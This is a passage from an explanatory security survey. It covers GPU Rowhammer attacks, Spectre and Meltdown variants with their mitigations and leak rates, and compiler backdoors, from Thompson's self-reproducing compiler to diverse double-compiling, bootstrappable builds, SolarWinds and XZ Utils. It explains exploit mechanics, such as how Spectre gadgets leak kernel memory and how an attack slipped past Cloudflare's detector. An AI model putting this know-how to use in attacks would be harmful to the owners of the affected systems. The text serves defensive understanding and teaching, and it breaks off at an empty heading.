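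Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid a $600 bounty. The attack still required ECC to be off. This condition is realistic because two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default, and turning it on can reduce speed by up to 10% and available memory by about 6%.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then removed that condition. Earlier GPU attacks had spent as much effort on decoy rows as on real targets. Repeating reads to the targets didn't help, because the card merges repeated reads of the same row into one. The researchers found that it usually doesn't merge reads from different groups of threads. They also found that the card's version of TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer the targets hard for five intervals and use only decoys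 in the sixth.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | IOMMU | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | not relevant | off |
| GeForge | 18 | off | off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | on | off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | off | off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | on | works with ECC on |

The researchers counted GPUThor's bit flips with ECC off. On another card, the A5000, GPUThor reached about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, not far from Blacksmith's 550,000 on DDR4. The low flip counts in earlier attacks had made graphics memory look far more robust than it was.

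With so many flips, some land in the same word. Across four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, which it can miss. When ECC detects a double flip, the card shuts down until someone resets it. On the A6000 this happened about once an hour, often enough for sabotage, and after nine such errors in one bank the card is marked as defective. The shutdown also comes about 10 milliseconds late, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. The researchers used this gap to gain elevated privileges with ECC on.

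They informed Nvidia in April 2026, and the company asked them to keep the findings confidential until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice. All these attacks target cards with GDDR6 memory. Many GPUs in AI data centres use high-bandwidth memory instead, and the GPUBreach researchers knew of no successful Rowhammer attack on those cards.

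## Meltdown, Spectre and transient execution

Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, let a program read memory that it has no permission to read, whereas Rowhammer lets a program change memory that it has no permission to write. Meltdown and Spectre both exploit work that the processor starts and then discards.

### Work that the processor discards

A modern processor could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. To avoid wasting that time, it executes instructions out of order. It starts any later instruction whose inputs are ready, and makes the results final only in the order the program specifies.

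Often the processor can't determine which instruction comes next, because the program branches one way or the other depending on a value that hasn't arrived yet. It then guesses, using a branch predictor that records how earlier branches went, and continues from there. This is called speculative execution, and it saves time when the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch. Instructions that run but have their results discarded are called transient.

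When the processor discards transient instructions, it restores the program's registers and memory but not the cache. Anything they fetched stays there, and an attacker can detect it by timing memory accesses, as in the attacks on AES.

The researchers who introduced Spectre, Paul Kocher among them, recorded the assumption that had made this acceptable: because processors undo the results of a wrong guess, people took wrong guesses to be safe. Trujillo and Yan (2026), in *TONTOU*, a paper on one of the latest variants, likewise recall that designers saw wrong guesses mainly as a performance problem. By the usual definition of a correct processor they were right, since the instruction set doesn't mention the cache. (A few warnings about such shared hardware date from the 1990s.)

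### Spectre variant 1

Suppose a program that holds secrets takes an index from an outsider and checks that it is below 16, the length of a table. If it is, the program reads that entry and uses its value to choose a position in a second, larger table. The check is correct, so the outsider should never get anything from beyond the end of the first table.

The attacker first requests valid entries many times, which trains the branch predictor to predict that the check will succeed. They then push the stored length out of the cache, so the next check must wait for main memory.

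Suppose the first table starts at address 1,000, and a secret byte at address 5,000 has the value 75. The attacker asks for entry 4,000. The processor can't yet compare 4,000 with the table's length, so it predicts that the check will succeed. It reads address 5,000, gets 75, and fetches position 75 of the second table. When the length, 16, arrives, the processor finds that 4,000 is too large, discards this work and refuses the request, as the programmer intended.

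Position 75 of the second table is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 positions that a byte could have selected. Most take around 100 nanoseconds because they come from main memory, but number 75 answers in a few nanoseconds, so the secret byte is 75. To get the next byte, the attacker asks for entry 4,001. (The positions must lie far enough apart to occupy separate cache lines. With a gap of 4,096 bytes, number 75 starts 307,200 bytes into the table.)

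Reading all 256 positions takes about 26 microseconds, which would allow almost 40,000 bytes a second if the attack had no other steps. With the training included, the first demonstration read about 10,000 bytes a second on an Intel laptop, with fewer than one byte in 10,000 wrong. Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm were all vulnerable. A JavaScript version of the attack read memory belonging to the browser that ran it, so a malicious web page could in principle read data from another site open in the same process.

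### Spectre variant 2

Variant 1 requires victim code that reads a value and then uses it to choose an address. Variant 2 gives the attacker far more code to choose from, because it can redirect the victim's speculative execution elsewhere in the program.

Spectre variant 2 exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. For example, an operating system uses one to call the right driver for a device. While the processor waits for the destination to arrive from memory, it checks the branch target buffer, a table of where earlier jumps went.

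To save space, this buffer identifies each jump by only part of its address. If it kept only the last three digits, a jump at address 41,568 in the attacker's program would share an entry with a jump at 97,568 in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. The attacker could then jump repeatedly from 41,568 to an address of their choice. When the kernel reached 97,568, the processor would predict the same destination and transiently run whatever kernel code was there.

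The attacker picks in advance a short run of existing instructions, called a disclosure gadget, that reads a secret and then touches a cache line that depends on the secret. Reviewing the kernel's logic doesn't reveal the danger, because the kernel would never actually jump to the gadget.

Google's Project Zero used variant 2 to read a host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer that cloud companies rent out. The attack read about 1,500 bytes a second after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation.

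### Meltdown

Meltdown works without a victim's code or a mistrained predictor. Operating systems in 2018 kept the kernel's memory mapped in every program's address space to make calls to the kernel fast. They relied on the processor to stop ordinary programs from reading that memory.

The attacker's own program read a kernel address and used the value to select a cache line. Most Intel processors rejected the read only when it was due to become final, and until then later instructions could use the forbidden value. If the value was 75, line 75 was already in the cache by the time the processor rejected the read.

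The Meltdown researchers read kernel memory at about 500 kilobytes a second, roughly fifty times the rate of the first Spectre demonstration. At that speed, copying 16 gigabytes takes about nine and a half hours. The kernel's address space typically included all of physical memory, so the attacker could read other programs' data as well. Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor then in use, along with some IBM processors and a few Arm designs. AMD's processors were not affected because they didn't pass the forbidden value to later instructions.

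### The first defences and their costs

Kernel page-table isolation stops Meltdown by removing almost all of the kernel from the address space that a program uses, so a transient read of the removed memory finds no data. The technique was ready quickly because researchers had proposed an early form, called KAISER, in 2017 to stop programs from finding out where the kernel was in memory. It slows programs because the system has to change page tables at every call to the kernel. Its Linux developers gave 5% as a typical slowdown and about 30% for the worst case they found, a networking test that called the kernel constantly. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, measured slowdowns of 8% to 19% on some database workloads with its first set of patches for Meltdown and Spectre.

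Google devised the retpoline to defend against variant 2. It replaces an indirect branch with a return instruction, which processors predict separately, using a small stack of return addresses from recent calls. The retpoline first puts a harmless address on top of this stack, so any speculation ends up in a loop that does nothing. Google reported a negligible effect on the performance of its own services, though code with many indirect branches slows down more.

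Defending against Variant 1 requires changes to individual programs. One defense is a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it knows the result of a check. Developers of the LLVM compiler found that adding a barrier after every check cut the throughput of a large server application by 62%. Linux's developers therefore protect only the checks they consider exposed, often with a faster method that forces an out-of-range index to zero. Someone has to find all of those checks, and missing one may be enough to allow an attack.

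Browser makers first made their browsers' clocks less precise and then adopted site isolation, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes. JavaScript may still be able to read everything in its own process, but site isolation is meant to keep other websites' data out of that process. Google reported that site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%.

### Why hardware changes fixed Meltdown but not Spectre

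Meltdown lets a program read data that the processor is supposed to protect. The processor already checks whether the program has permission, so a designer can make it withhold the data when the check fails. Intel did this in later processors, with little effect on speed.

Related attacks kept appearing because the hardware had other places where it passed data to the wrong instruction. Foreshadow, in 2018, read secrets from SGX enclaves. A family of attacks in 2019, including ZombieLoad, took data from small buffers inside Intel processors. Downfall, in 2023, did something similar using an instruction that collects scattered values from memory, and Intel warned that its fix could slow some programs by up to 50%. In each case, engineers could identify the fault and remove it from the next design.

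In variant 1, by contrast, the program has permission to read the secret, and only its own check on the index prevents the outsider from obtaining it. The processor can't distinguish that check from millions of others, such as those that decide whether a loop has finished. Waiting for all of them would remove most of the benefit of speculation.

Spectre's discoverers argued that a sound solution would require new instruction sets as well as new chips, so that hardware and software designers could agree on what a processor is allowed to leak. In the meantime, variant 2 looked easier to address than variant 1, because a processor tracks whether it is running the kernel or an ordinary program and can at least try to keep the predictions for each separate.

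### AMD's returns

The retpoline relied on attackers finding it much harder to manipulate predictions for returns than for other indirect branches. In July 2022, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich refuted this assumption with Retbleed. On some Intel processors, a long series of returns can empty the return stack, and the processor then falls back on the branch target buffer, which an attacker can poison. On AMD's processors, a poisoned entry in the buffer could override the return stack. Wikner and Razavi measured the overhead of the Linux patches at 14% on AMD and 39% on Intel.

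AMD's next defence sent every kernel return through one central return instruction and cleaned that instruction's entry in the buffer whenever a program entered the kernel. This defence assumed that only a branch could trigger a branch prediction, but according to Trujillo and Yan, Phantom showed that the processor may predict a jump at an address that contains none and briefly follow the prediction before decoding the instruction there. In 2023, Inception, an attack Trujillo helped develop, used such phantom calls to fill the return stack with addresses the attacker chose.

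The replacement, saferet, cleans the return stack just before each return. A dummy call puts a safe address on top of the return stack, then saferet adjusts the program's real stack to match and executes the return. The processor speculatively jumps to the safe address, then corrects itself and continues to the proper destination.

### Intel's separation of kernel and user predictions

Intel built its main defence into newer processors, which prevent the kernel from using prediction entries created by ordinary programs. Branch History Injection, published by the VUSec research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in March 2022, bypassed this defence without creating a forbidden entry. When a processor predicts an indirect branch, it also uses the history of recent jumps, and that history still included jumps made by the attacker's program. By arranging the history, the attacker could make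 the processor use the wrong one of the kernel's own entries.

The first version of the attack relied on eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. Linux distributions restricted eBPF to privileged users, and many people considered the problem solved. In 2024, VUSec found gadgets in the kernel's existing code, so the attack no longer needed eBPF. Intel then recommended clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel, or using a processor setting that keeps user and kernel histories apart.

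These measures are all based on the assumption that an attacker has to influence the kernel's predictions from outside. VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) disproved this by showing that an attacker can use ordinary system calls to make one kernel branch run in a way that causes another to mispredict. Even perfect separation between programs and the kernel wouldn't prevent this, because the training and the misprediction both happen inside the kernel.

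The project also uncovered two hardware flaws that worsened the problem. One affects only indirect branches in the lower half of a 64-byte cache line, so software can avoid it by moving those branches to the upper half. The other affects Intel's recent Lion Cove cores, and Intel fixed it with a microcode update.

The separation between kernel and user predictions was also imperfect. A processor updates its predictor a little after the jump that caused the update, and a program may enter the kernel in the meantime. According to Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), nobody had established whether processors always kept these events in the right order. Intel's processors didn't. They distinguished correctly between the two kinds of prediction, but sometimes applied the label too late, so a jump made by an ordinary program could produce a prediction labelled as the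 kernel's.

*Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports that two features intended to give the branch predictor a more accurate history can alter that history in ways an attacker can use. It also reports that manufacturers had documented neither feature well.

### From a virtual machine to its host

VMScape, which ETH Zurich researchers published in September 2025, exploits incomplete separation between a virtual machine's predictions and those of its host. Processors kept a virtual machine's predictions away from the host's kernel, but much of the software that runs a virtual machine is an ordinary program on the host, such as QEMU, which simulates the virtual machine's disks. On AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake processors, a customer's virtual machine could still influence QEMU's predictions.

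SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they found and extracted a disk-encryption key within 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, on a Zen 4 machine. The attack worked in the default configuration, without changes to the host's software. Linux now clears the predictor when control passes from a virtual machine to a program such as QEMU. It doesn't need to do this on every exit from the virtual machine, so the performance overhead is low.

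### An interrupt in a gap of two instructions

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of these defences clean or isolate the predictor at one moment and depend on it later. The gap may be long when a defence acts on entry to the kernel. In saferet, it is two instructions. Engineers had assumed that nothing could go wrong during the gap because the processor was running known, harmless kernel code.

An interrupt can divert the kernel at almost any instruction. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers with nanosecond resolution. When a timer expires, the processor stops what it is doing and runs kernel code called an interrupt handler. The attacker sets the timer to expire inside the gap. People had thought the handler would only add noise to the predictor.

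On AMD's Zen 2, Trujillo and Yan used Inception to put their chosen address on the return stack while the handler was running, after saferet had cleaned the stack. They made the gap easier to hit by pushing the instructions in it out of the cache, which slowed the kernel down. With every default defence switched on, the complete attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found the file of password hashes (scrambled passwords) in 18 minutes. The same method produced no wrong predictions on Zen 4.

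The Intel results are weaker. The handler's own jumps changed the branch history enough to cause a wrong prediction in about 37 of every 100,000 tries on a Cascade Lake server processor and 220 on the newer Arrow Lake. The researchers had added both the vulnerable branches and the disclosure gadget to the kernel, and had widened the gap by making the kernel write 8,192 bytes in that time. They didn't demonstrate a complete attack on an unmodified Intel machine.

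Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel in February 2026. AMD planned a kernel change. Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid a discretionary bonus, but judged that no mitigation was needed, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors" and its existing guidance already covered this category of attack. The lack of an end-to-end attack gives some support to the first reason. The second is less convincing, since the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and Linux's default settings don't stop the technique. Arm, informed in April, classed the behaviour as "passive leakage", which it doesn't actively protect against.

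Earlier work had found that Intel's setting for isolating branch history completely disabled history-based prediction in the kernel. That still appeared to be true on Raptor Lake, where the researchers saw no wrong predictions, but unexpectedly not on Arrow Lake. They suspect that Intel changed how the setting works between generations while keeping its name. If so, testing one generation doesn't show that the next is safe.

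### Predictions that outlive the code

The most recent attack exploits just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs. Browsers use them to speed up JavaScript. The compilers delete code that is no longer needed and put new code in the same memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) found that the processor then ensures that the new code runs, but may keep its old records of where jumps used to land.

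The attacker gets the compiler to create one piece of code and jumps to it repeatedly. The compiler then deletes that piece and places another over part of the same memory. At the next jump, the processor speculatively goes to the old entry point, which may now be in the middle of an instruction. Intel's instructions vary in length, so the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions when it starts partway through one. VUSec hid a disclosure gadget in the constants of an otherwise harmless program.

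The complete attack targets classic BPF, an older and simpler relative of eBPF that Linux still lets ordinary programs use. Its uses include installing security filters that limit a program's own access to the kernel. VUSec removed one filter, installed another in its place, and read the administrator's password hash from memory. An optional Linux setting scrambles the constants in these filters, but VUSec bypassed it by encoding the gadget in jump distances instead.

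Published speeds for this attack conflict. VUSec gives 8 bytes a second for its exploit, while TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* (2026) gives an "expected" rate of 5.7 kilobytes a second on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and 5.4 on Lion Cove. VUSec's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the discoverers' own account of the working attack. It also fits the demonstration times in a Polish report, Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory* (2026), which gives about three minutes on Raptor Cove and five on Lion Cove. Three minutes at 8 bytes a second yields 1,440 bytes, or 180 eight-byte memory addresses. VUSec followed such addresses from one kernel record to the next until it reached the hash, so it did not need to copy memory in bulk.

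For each main variant 2 attack, the table shows the fastest rate its discoverers reported. The measurements were made on different machines and sometimes against different targets, so they give only a rough idea of relative danger.

| Attack | Year | Processor | Leak rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Intel | 160 bytes |
| Retbleed | 2022 | Intel Coffee Lake | 219 bytes |
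| Retbleed | 2022 | AMD Zen 2 | 3.9 kilobytes |
| Inception | 2023 | AMD Zen 4 | 39 bytes |
| Branch History Injection without eBPF | 2024 | Intel | 3.5 kilobytes |
| Training Solo | 2025 | Intel | 17 kilobytes |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel Raptor Lake | 5.6 kilobytes |
| VMScape | 2025 | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes |
| TONTOU | 2026 | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes |
| Branch Target Reuse | 2026 | Intel | 8 bytes |

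At 8 bytes a second, copying 16 gigabytes would take 68 years. A low rate therefore protects bulk data but does little to protect a password hash or an encryption key if the attacker can locate it.

Branch Target Reuse also affects other software, though less severely so far. In Firefox, VUSec confirmed that stale predictions survive on Intel processors and estimated a leak of tens of bytes a second, but didn't build a complete attack. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs untrusted code in a sandbox, a stale prediction could make the processor skip the step that confines memory reads to the sandbox. But the runtime's other activity happened to erase the predictions before VUSec could use them. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* (2026) reports that every processor VUSec evaluated was affected, including models from AMD and Arm.

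The hardware makers replied that software should use the mechanisms they already provide. Linux now issues a barrier that clears branch predictions on all cores when a classic BPF program reuses memory from an earlier one. According to the patch description in *CVE-2026-64508*, an entry in the OSV database of software vulnerabilities, this flush doesn't cover very large blocks of code. The patch assumes this is safe because programs from unprivileged users are always much smaller. The kernel issues a warning if that stops being true.

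The fix also depends on the barrier working correctly. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, showed that a microcode bug in Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores let some return predictions survive it. Oracle chose to randomize where GraalVM places its code, and Mozilla considered using the barrier in Firefox but prioritized site isolation.

### Other processors

Most of this research concerns Intel and AMD processors running Linux, a focus that reflects researchers' habits as well as the hardware. Oliveira and Dutra (2026), in *µVM*, point out this bias and say that Spectre variant 2 also affects Arm and RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may use. Existing Spectre tests are hard to reuse because they are closely tied to one processor and operating system, so Oliveira and Dutra designed a common low-level language for writing them.

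Whether a RISC-V chip is vulnerable depends on its use of speculation, not on the instruction set. Simple chips may hardly speculate, but fast ones need to. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley reproduced Spectre on BOOM, an open-source, out-of-order RISC-V design.

*iEnFlow* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a form of variant 1 on Apple's processors and found the kernel's location in memory despite macOS's defences. The attacks could use leaks from the branch predictor itself, so protecting only the cache would not prevent them.

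### Spectre over a network, against Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for many customers on shared machines. Giving each customer a separate process would take a lot of computing resources, so Cloudflare ran many of them in one process and watched for suspicious behaviour. A Spectre attack usually causes an abnormal number of wrong branch predictions. When the monitoring system, called Dynamic Process Isolation, detected this pattern in a program, it moved the program into its own process.

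In 2026, researchers attacked this service remotely and extracted a login token from a Worker. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* gives two reasons the monitoring failed. First, messages that kept a network connection open let the attacking program run for hours, long enough to finish before isolation took effect. Second, heavy traffic on the connection disguised the attack. The detector divided the number of wrong predictions by another measure of processor activity, which rises when a program handles a lot of traffic. The traffic therefore lowered the resulting score, making the attack look like a normal program busy with network messages.

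The Hacker News reports that the researchers concluded the defence, as Cloudflare had deployed it, "was insufficient", and that they accessed no customer data. Cloudflare said it had found no signs that anyone had exploited the weakness over the previous three years. It improved the detector and added hardware protection around each customer's memory. It also adopted a sandbox that makes that gadget harder to use, but warned that other gadgets might still work.

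## Compiler backdoors that leave no trace in source code

Spectre attacks programs as written, whereas a compiler backdoor changes a program before it runs. The compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor carries out. Because a large binary is extremely slow to read, reviewers read the source code instead and assume that the compiler translates it faithfully.

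A compiler is a program, so it has to be compiled too. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, because they know that language well and the compiler's own source is a demanding test. The first version has to be written in a language that already has a compiler, or in machine code by hand. After that, each version can compile the source of the next. Anyone who installs the latest version therefore depends on a chain of earlier binaries that may go back decades.

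### An idea from an Air Force report

*Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) explained how an attacker could use this dependence. Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, were testing Multics, an operating system designed from the start with security as a main goal. An intruder could add a trap door (a hidden way back in) to the system's binary, where no source listing would show it, but recompiling the system would remove it.

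Karger and Schell proposed a compiler that would insert a trap door whenever it compiled the most privileged part of Multics. The compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, so it could also insert the trap door into new versions of itself. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler trap doors, and that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum for a foreign agent.

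Karger and Schell didn't build a compiler trap door, but they planted a simpler, deliberately harmless one in the Multics development system at MIT. In *Thirty Years Later*, they recall that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon (Karger and Schell, 2002). Their report contained a hint about the trap door, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that the Pentagon could recompile Multics itself, a precaution that a compiler trap door would have defeated.

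Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the report and built the attack. He described it in his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), credits the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" because he could no longer find the reference.

### Thompson's three stages

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. This looks impossible, because a program that contains a copy of itself would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as this English sentence does:

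Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson's program works similarly. It stores most of its text as a list of numbers, prints the list, and then prints the text the numbers stand for. He points out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

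In the second stage, a compiler retains information that its source code no longer contains. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The compiler's source could define \v as \v, but a compiler that doesn't already support \v will reject this circular definition. The developer therefore defines \v as 11, compiles the source, and installs the result. The new compiler supports \v, so the developer can change the source back to the circular definition. Every later compiler will produce 11, although the number appears only in the binary.

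The third stage combines the two. Thompson added a rule to the compiler's source that recognized Unix's login program and made it accept a second password, known only to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this rule, so he added another that recognized the compiler itself and inserted both rules into it. The second rule needs the self-reproducing trick, because it must insert a copy of itself. He compiled this source once, installed the result, and then restored the original source.

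From then on, a reviewer can read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding the backdoor, because the source code doesn't contain it. Recompiling both from clean source doesn't help, since the only available compiler puts the rules back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead of the compiler.

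### The original code

Thompson kept the program for almost fifty years and said in 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, who worked on the Go programming language, asked for it that September. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) dates the program to between June 1974 and June 1975. The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script.

The backdoor works by editing text, which is simpler than the complicated analysis deep inside the compiler that Cox had expected. It checks each line of source code as the compiler reads it. When it finds the line of the login program that scrambles the typed password, it appends code that accepts the secret password. When it recognizes the compiler's source, it adds its own code to it. It does nothing if the programmer asks to see the text at this intermediate stage, because the additions would be visible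 there.

Cox ran the backdoored compiler in an emulator of 1975 Unix. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the backdoored one 12,918. After installing the backdoored version, he recompiled the compiler and the login program from clean source. The new compiler was still 12,918 bytes, and the secret password let him log in as the administrator. The 20% increase in size is conspicuous only to someone who has a clean copy for comparison.

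Thompson also arranged for another group at Bell Labs, known as PWB, to take a copy. Accounts differ on whether the group caught it. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that nobody detected the attack. Cox compared several accounts and concluded that the group noticed its compiler growing each time it compiled itself, and eventually ended up with a clean one. The growth came from a bug that added an unnecessary zero byte in every generation. In 2023 Thompson said that the group had broken the backdoor without finding out what it was, which fits both versions. The code that Cox ran doesn't have the bug, so its victims wouldn't have seen their compiler grow.

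### Diverse double-compiling

Compiling a suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler should produce a version without the backdoor. But no two compilers choose exactly the same machine instructions, so the result will look very different from the suspect even if the suspect has no backdoor. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested a way around this in a short online post. David A. Wheeler developed it into a method he called diverse double-compiling.

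Let *A* be the suspect binary, *s* its source code and *T* an unrelated compiler. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that compiler *X* produces from *s*. The method has two steps:

stage 1 = c(*s*, *T*)

stage 2 = c(*s*, stage 1)

*T* generates the instructions in stage 1, so stage 1 differs from *A* and may be much slower. But it comes from the same source, so if *A* has no backdoor, the two should produce identical output when they compile the same program. Compiling *s* with a clean *A* reproduces *A*, so stage 2 should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains a backdoor, stage 2 will lack it, and the files will differ. If the suspect is Thompson's compiler, stage 2 should be the 10,724-byte file, not the 12,918-byte one.

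This simple version assumes that the compiler compiled itself. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extends the method to compilers that were compiled by an older version or a different program. The first step then uses the source of that parent compiler. The dissertation also gives a formal proof that the result is correct if certain assumptions hold, and Wheeler checked the proof with a theorem-proving program.

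The test assumes that the parent compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. *T* need not be deterministic, but it must interpret the source correctly. The other main assumption is that neither *T* nor the machine running the test contains a backdoor that affects this compilation, though *T* may be malicious in other ways. According to Cox, if the files match, either both compilers are clean or both insert the same backdoor. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler a defender might use, but the defender can choose one after the attack, use one older than the suspect compiler, or write a new one.

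Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including a Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted. For the corrupted compiler, the files differed, and the difference contained code that looked for a login program, which no compiler should do. Goerigk's clean version of the compiler passed the test.

The other two tests failed at first, for innocent reasons. Tcc, a small C compiler, had a bug that made it choose needlessly long versions of some instructions when it compiled itself. It also stored a 10-byte number in 12 bytes without clearing the last two. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the files matched. The test showed that the method works in practice, but it was weak evidence that tcc had no backdoor, because GCC had both built the original tcc and served as *T*.

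GCC is a much larger compiler that most Linux systems rely on. Wheeler checked version 3.0.4 with a compiler from Intel, which couldn't easily handle several newer versions. The files differed again, and he traced the cause to GCC's build process, which copied one library from the previous stage instead of rebuilding it. Once that was corrected, the files were identical. However, Wheeler had built this copy of GCC himself. Attempts to check the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, had failed because the Fedora project hadn't recorded enough information to recreate it.

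A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond, so somebody still has to read the source. In the "pop-up" attack Wheeler describes, an attacker puts a self-reproducing backdoor in the source of version 2, then removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 is used to compile version 3, the backdoor survives in version 3's binary. A defender who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 would miss it, but diverse double-compiling on version 3 would expose it.

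### Reproducible builds and a 357-byte seed

Wheeler's difficulty with Fedora is common. Compilers often put the date, the folder name or the user's name into a binary, so two honest people who compile the same source get different files. Cox's backdoored compiler differed slightly between two rounds because the binary included the name of its source file. A reproducible build removes these variations, so anyone can compile the published source and check that the result matches the published binary.

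Comparing independent builds with the official binary exposes tampering on the machine that made it, but not a backdoor in a compiler that everyone uses. Everyone would then get the same corrupted file, so the builds would still match.

Bootstrappable builds guard against a backdoored compiler by building software up from a program small enough to check by hand. Guix, a system for building and installing software, once started from a set of binaries that it couldn't build from source. It had cut this set to about 60 megabytes, a quarter of its original size. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a 357-byte program.

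That program, hex0, only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips comments and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a list of those digits with comments, so a person can compare source and binary byte by byte. This is why Guix counts the binary as source code. At a minute per byte, the comparison would take six hours, compared with about 120 years for the earlier 60 megabytes.

Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, hex1, and several more steps lead to M2-Planet, a simple compiler. M2-Planet builds Mes, which contains a C compiler written in Scheme, and the usual C tools are built from there. A backdoor in an old GCC binary cannot enter this chain. The 357 bytes don't include the operating system that runs the process or the program that directs the builds, so these need to be checked separately.

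Go's compiler never has to compile itself, because each release builds from an earlier one, back to version 1.4, which is written in C. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a hidden backdoor. That is true of the Go binaries, but someone still has to compile version 1.4 with a C compiler, which could itself contain a backdoor. If people start from different C compilers and produce the same Go binary, they have good evidence that none of those compilers inserted one.

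### Four attacks on real software

Lecture notes from NYU describe Induc, a virus found in 2009, as "the same attack" as Thompson's. The two are similar, but Induc did not modify the compiler. It infected computers that had Delphi, a programming tool for Windows, installed. It added itself to the source of a standard library file, compiled that file, and deleted the altered source. Every program then built on the machine included the infected library, and passed the virus on when it ran on another Delphi developer's computer. The first version did nothing except spread.

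In 2015, many Chinese developers downloaded Xcode, Apple's programming tool, from local file-sharing sites because Apple's servers were slow. Some copies contained an extra library, later known as XcodeGhost, that developers unknowingly built into their apps. It sent information about users' phones to the attackers. Apple reviewed the apps and approved them for its store, including a version of the messaging app WeChat. A developer could remove the malware by installing Xcode from Apple and recompiling the app.

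The attack on SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, targeted a server that compiled the company's network management software. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, installed a program that waited for compilation to start. It then swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor and restored the original when compilation finished. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as an update, which about 18,000 customers installed. The company's programmers could have inspected their stored source code at any time without seeing the backdoor.

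XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that, on some systems, would have let the holder of a particular key run commands through the SSH login service. The harmful machine code was in the public source repository, disguised as damaged files for testing. The script that unpacked it during compilation was only in the separate archive that Linux distributors download. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

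| Attack | Was the source that developers normally read clean? | Would an independent rebuild from the official source differ? | How did it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | yes | no, if it used the same compiler | the compiler copied it into new compilers |
| Induc | yes | yes, on an uninfected machine | infected programs altered other developers' libraries |
| XcodeGhost | yes | yes, with Apple's Xcode | developers kept using the altered tool |
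| SolarWinds | yes | yes | a program on the build server repeated the swap |
| XZ Utils | no, but the code was in disguise | no, if it used the release archive | it was part of the release |

Reproducible builds would have helped most against the SolarWinds attack, although outsiders couldn't have checked the builds because the source was private. They would not have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor when everyone built from the same archive. Comparing that archive with the public source repository would have revealed the extra script.

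None of these attackers needed a compiler that reproduces its own backdoor. Cox thinks this is because there are far easier ways to attack the software supply chain. That is plausible, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because the attack is designed to escape the usual checks and few people have applied diverse double-compiling to the compilers they use.

### Build systems in 2025 and 2026

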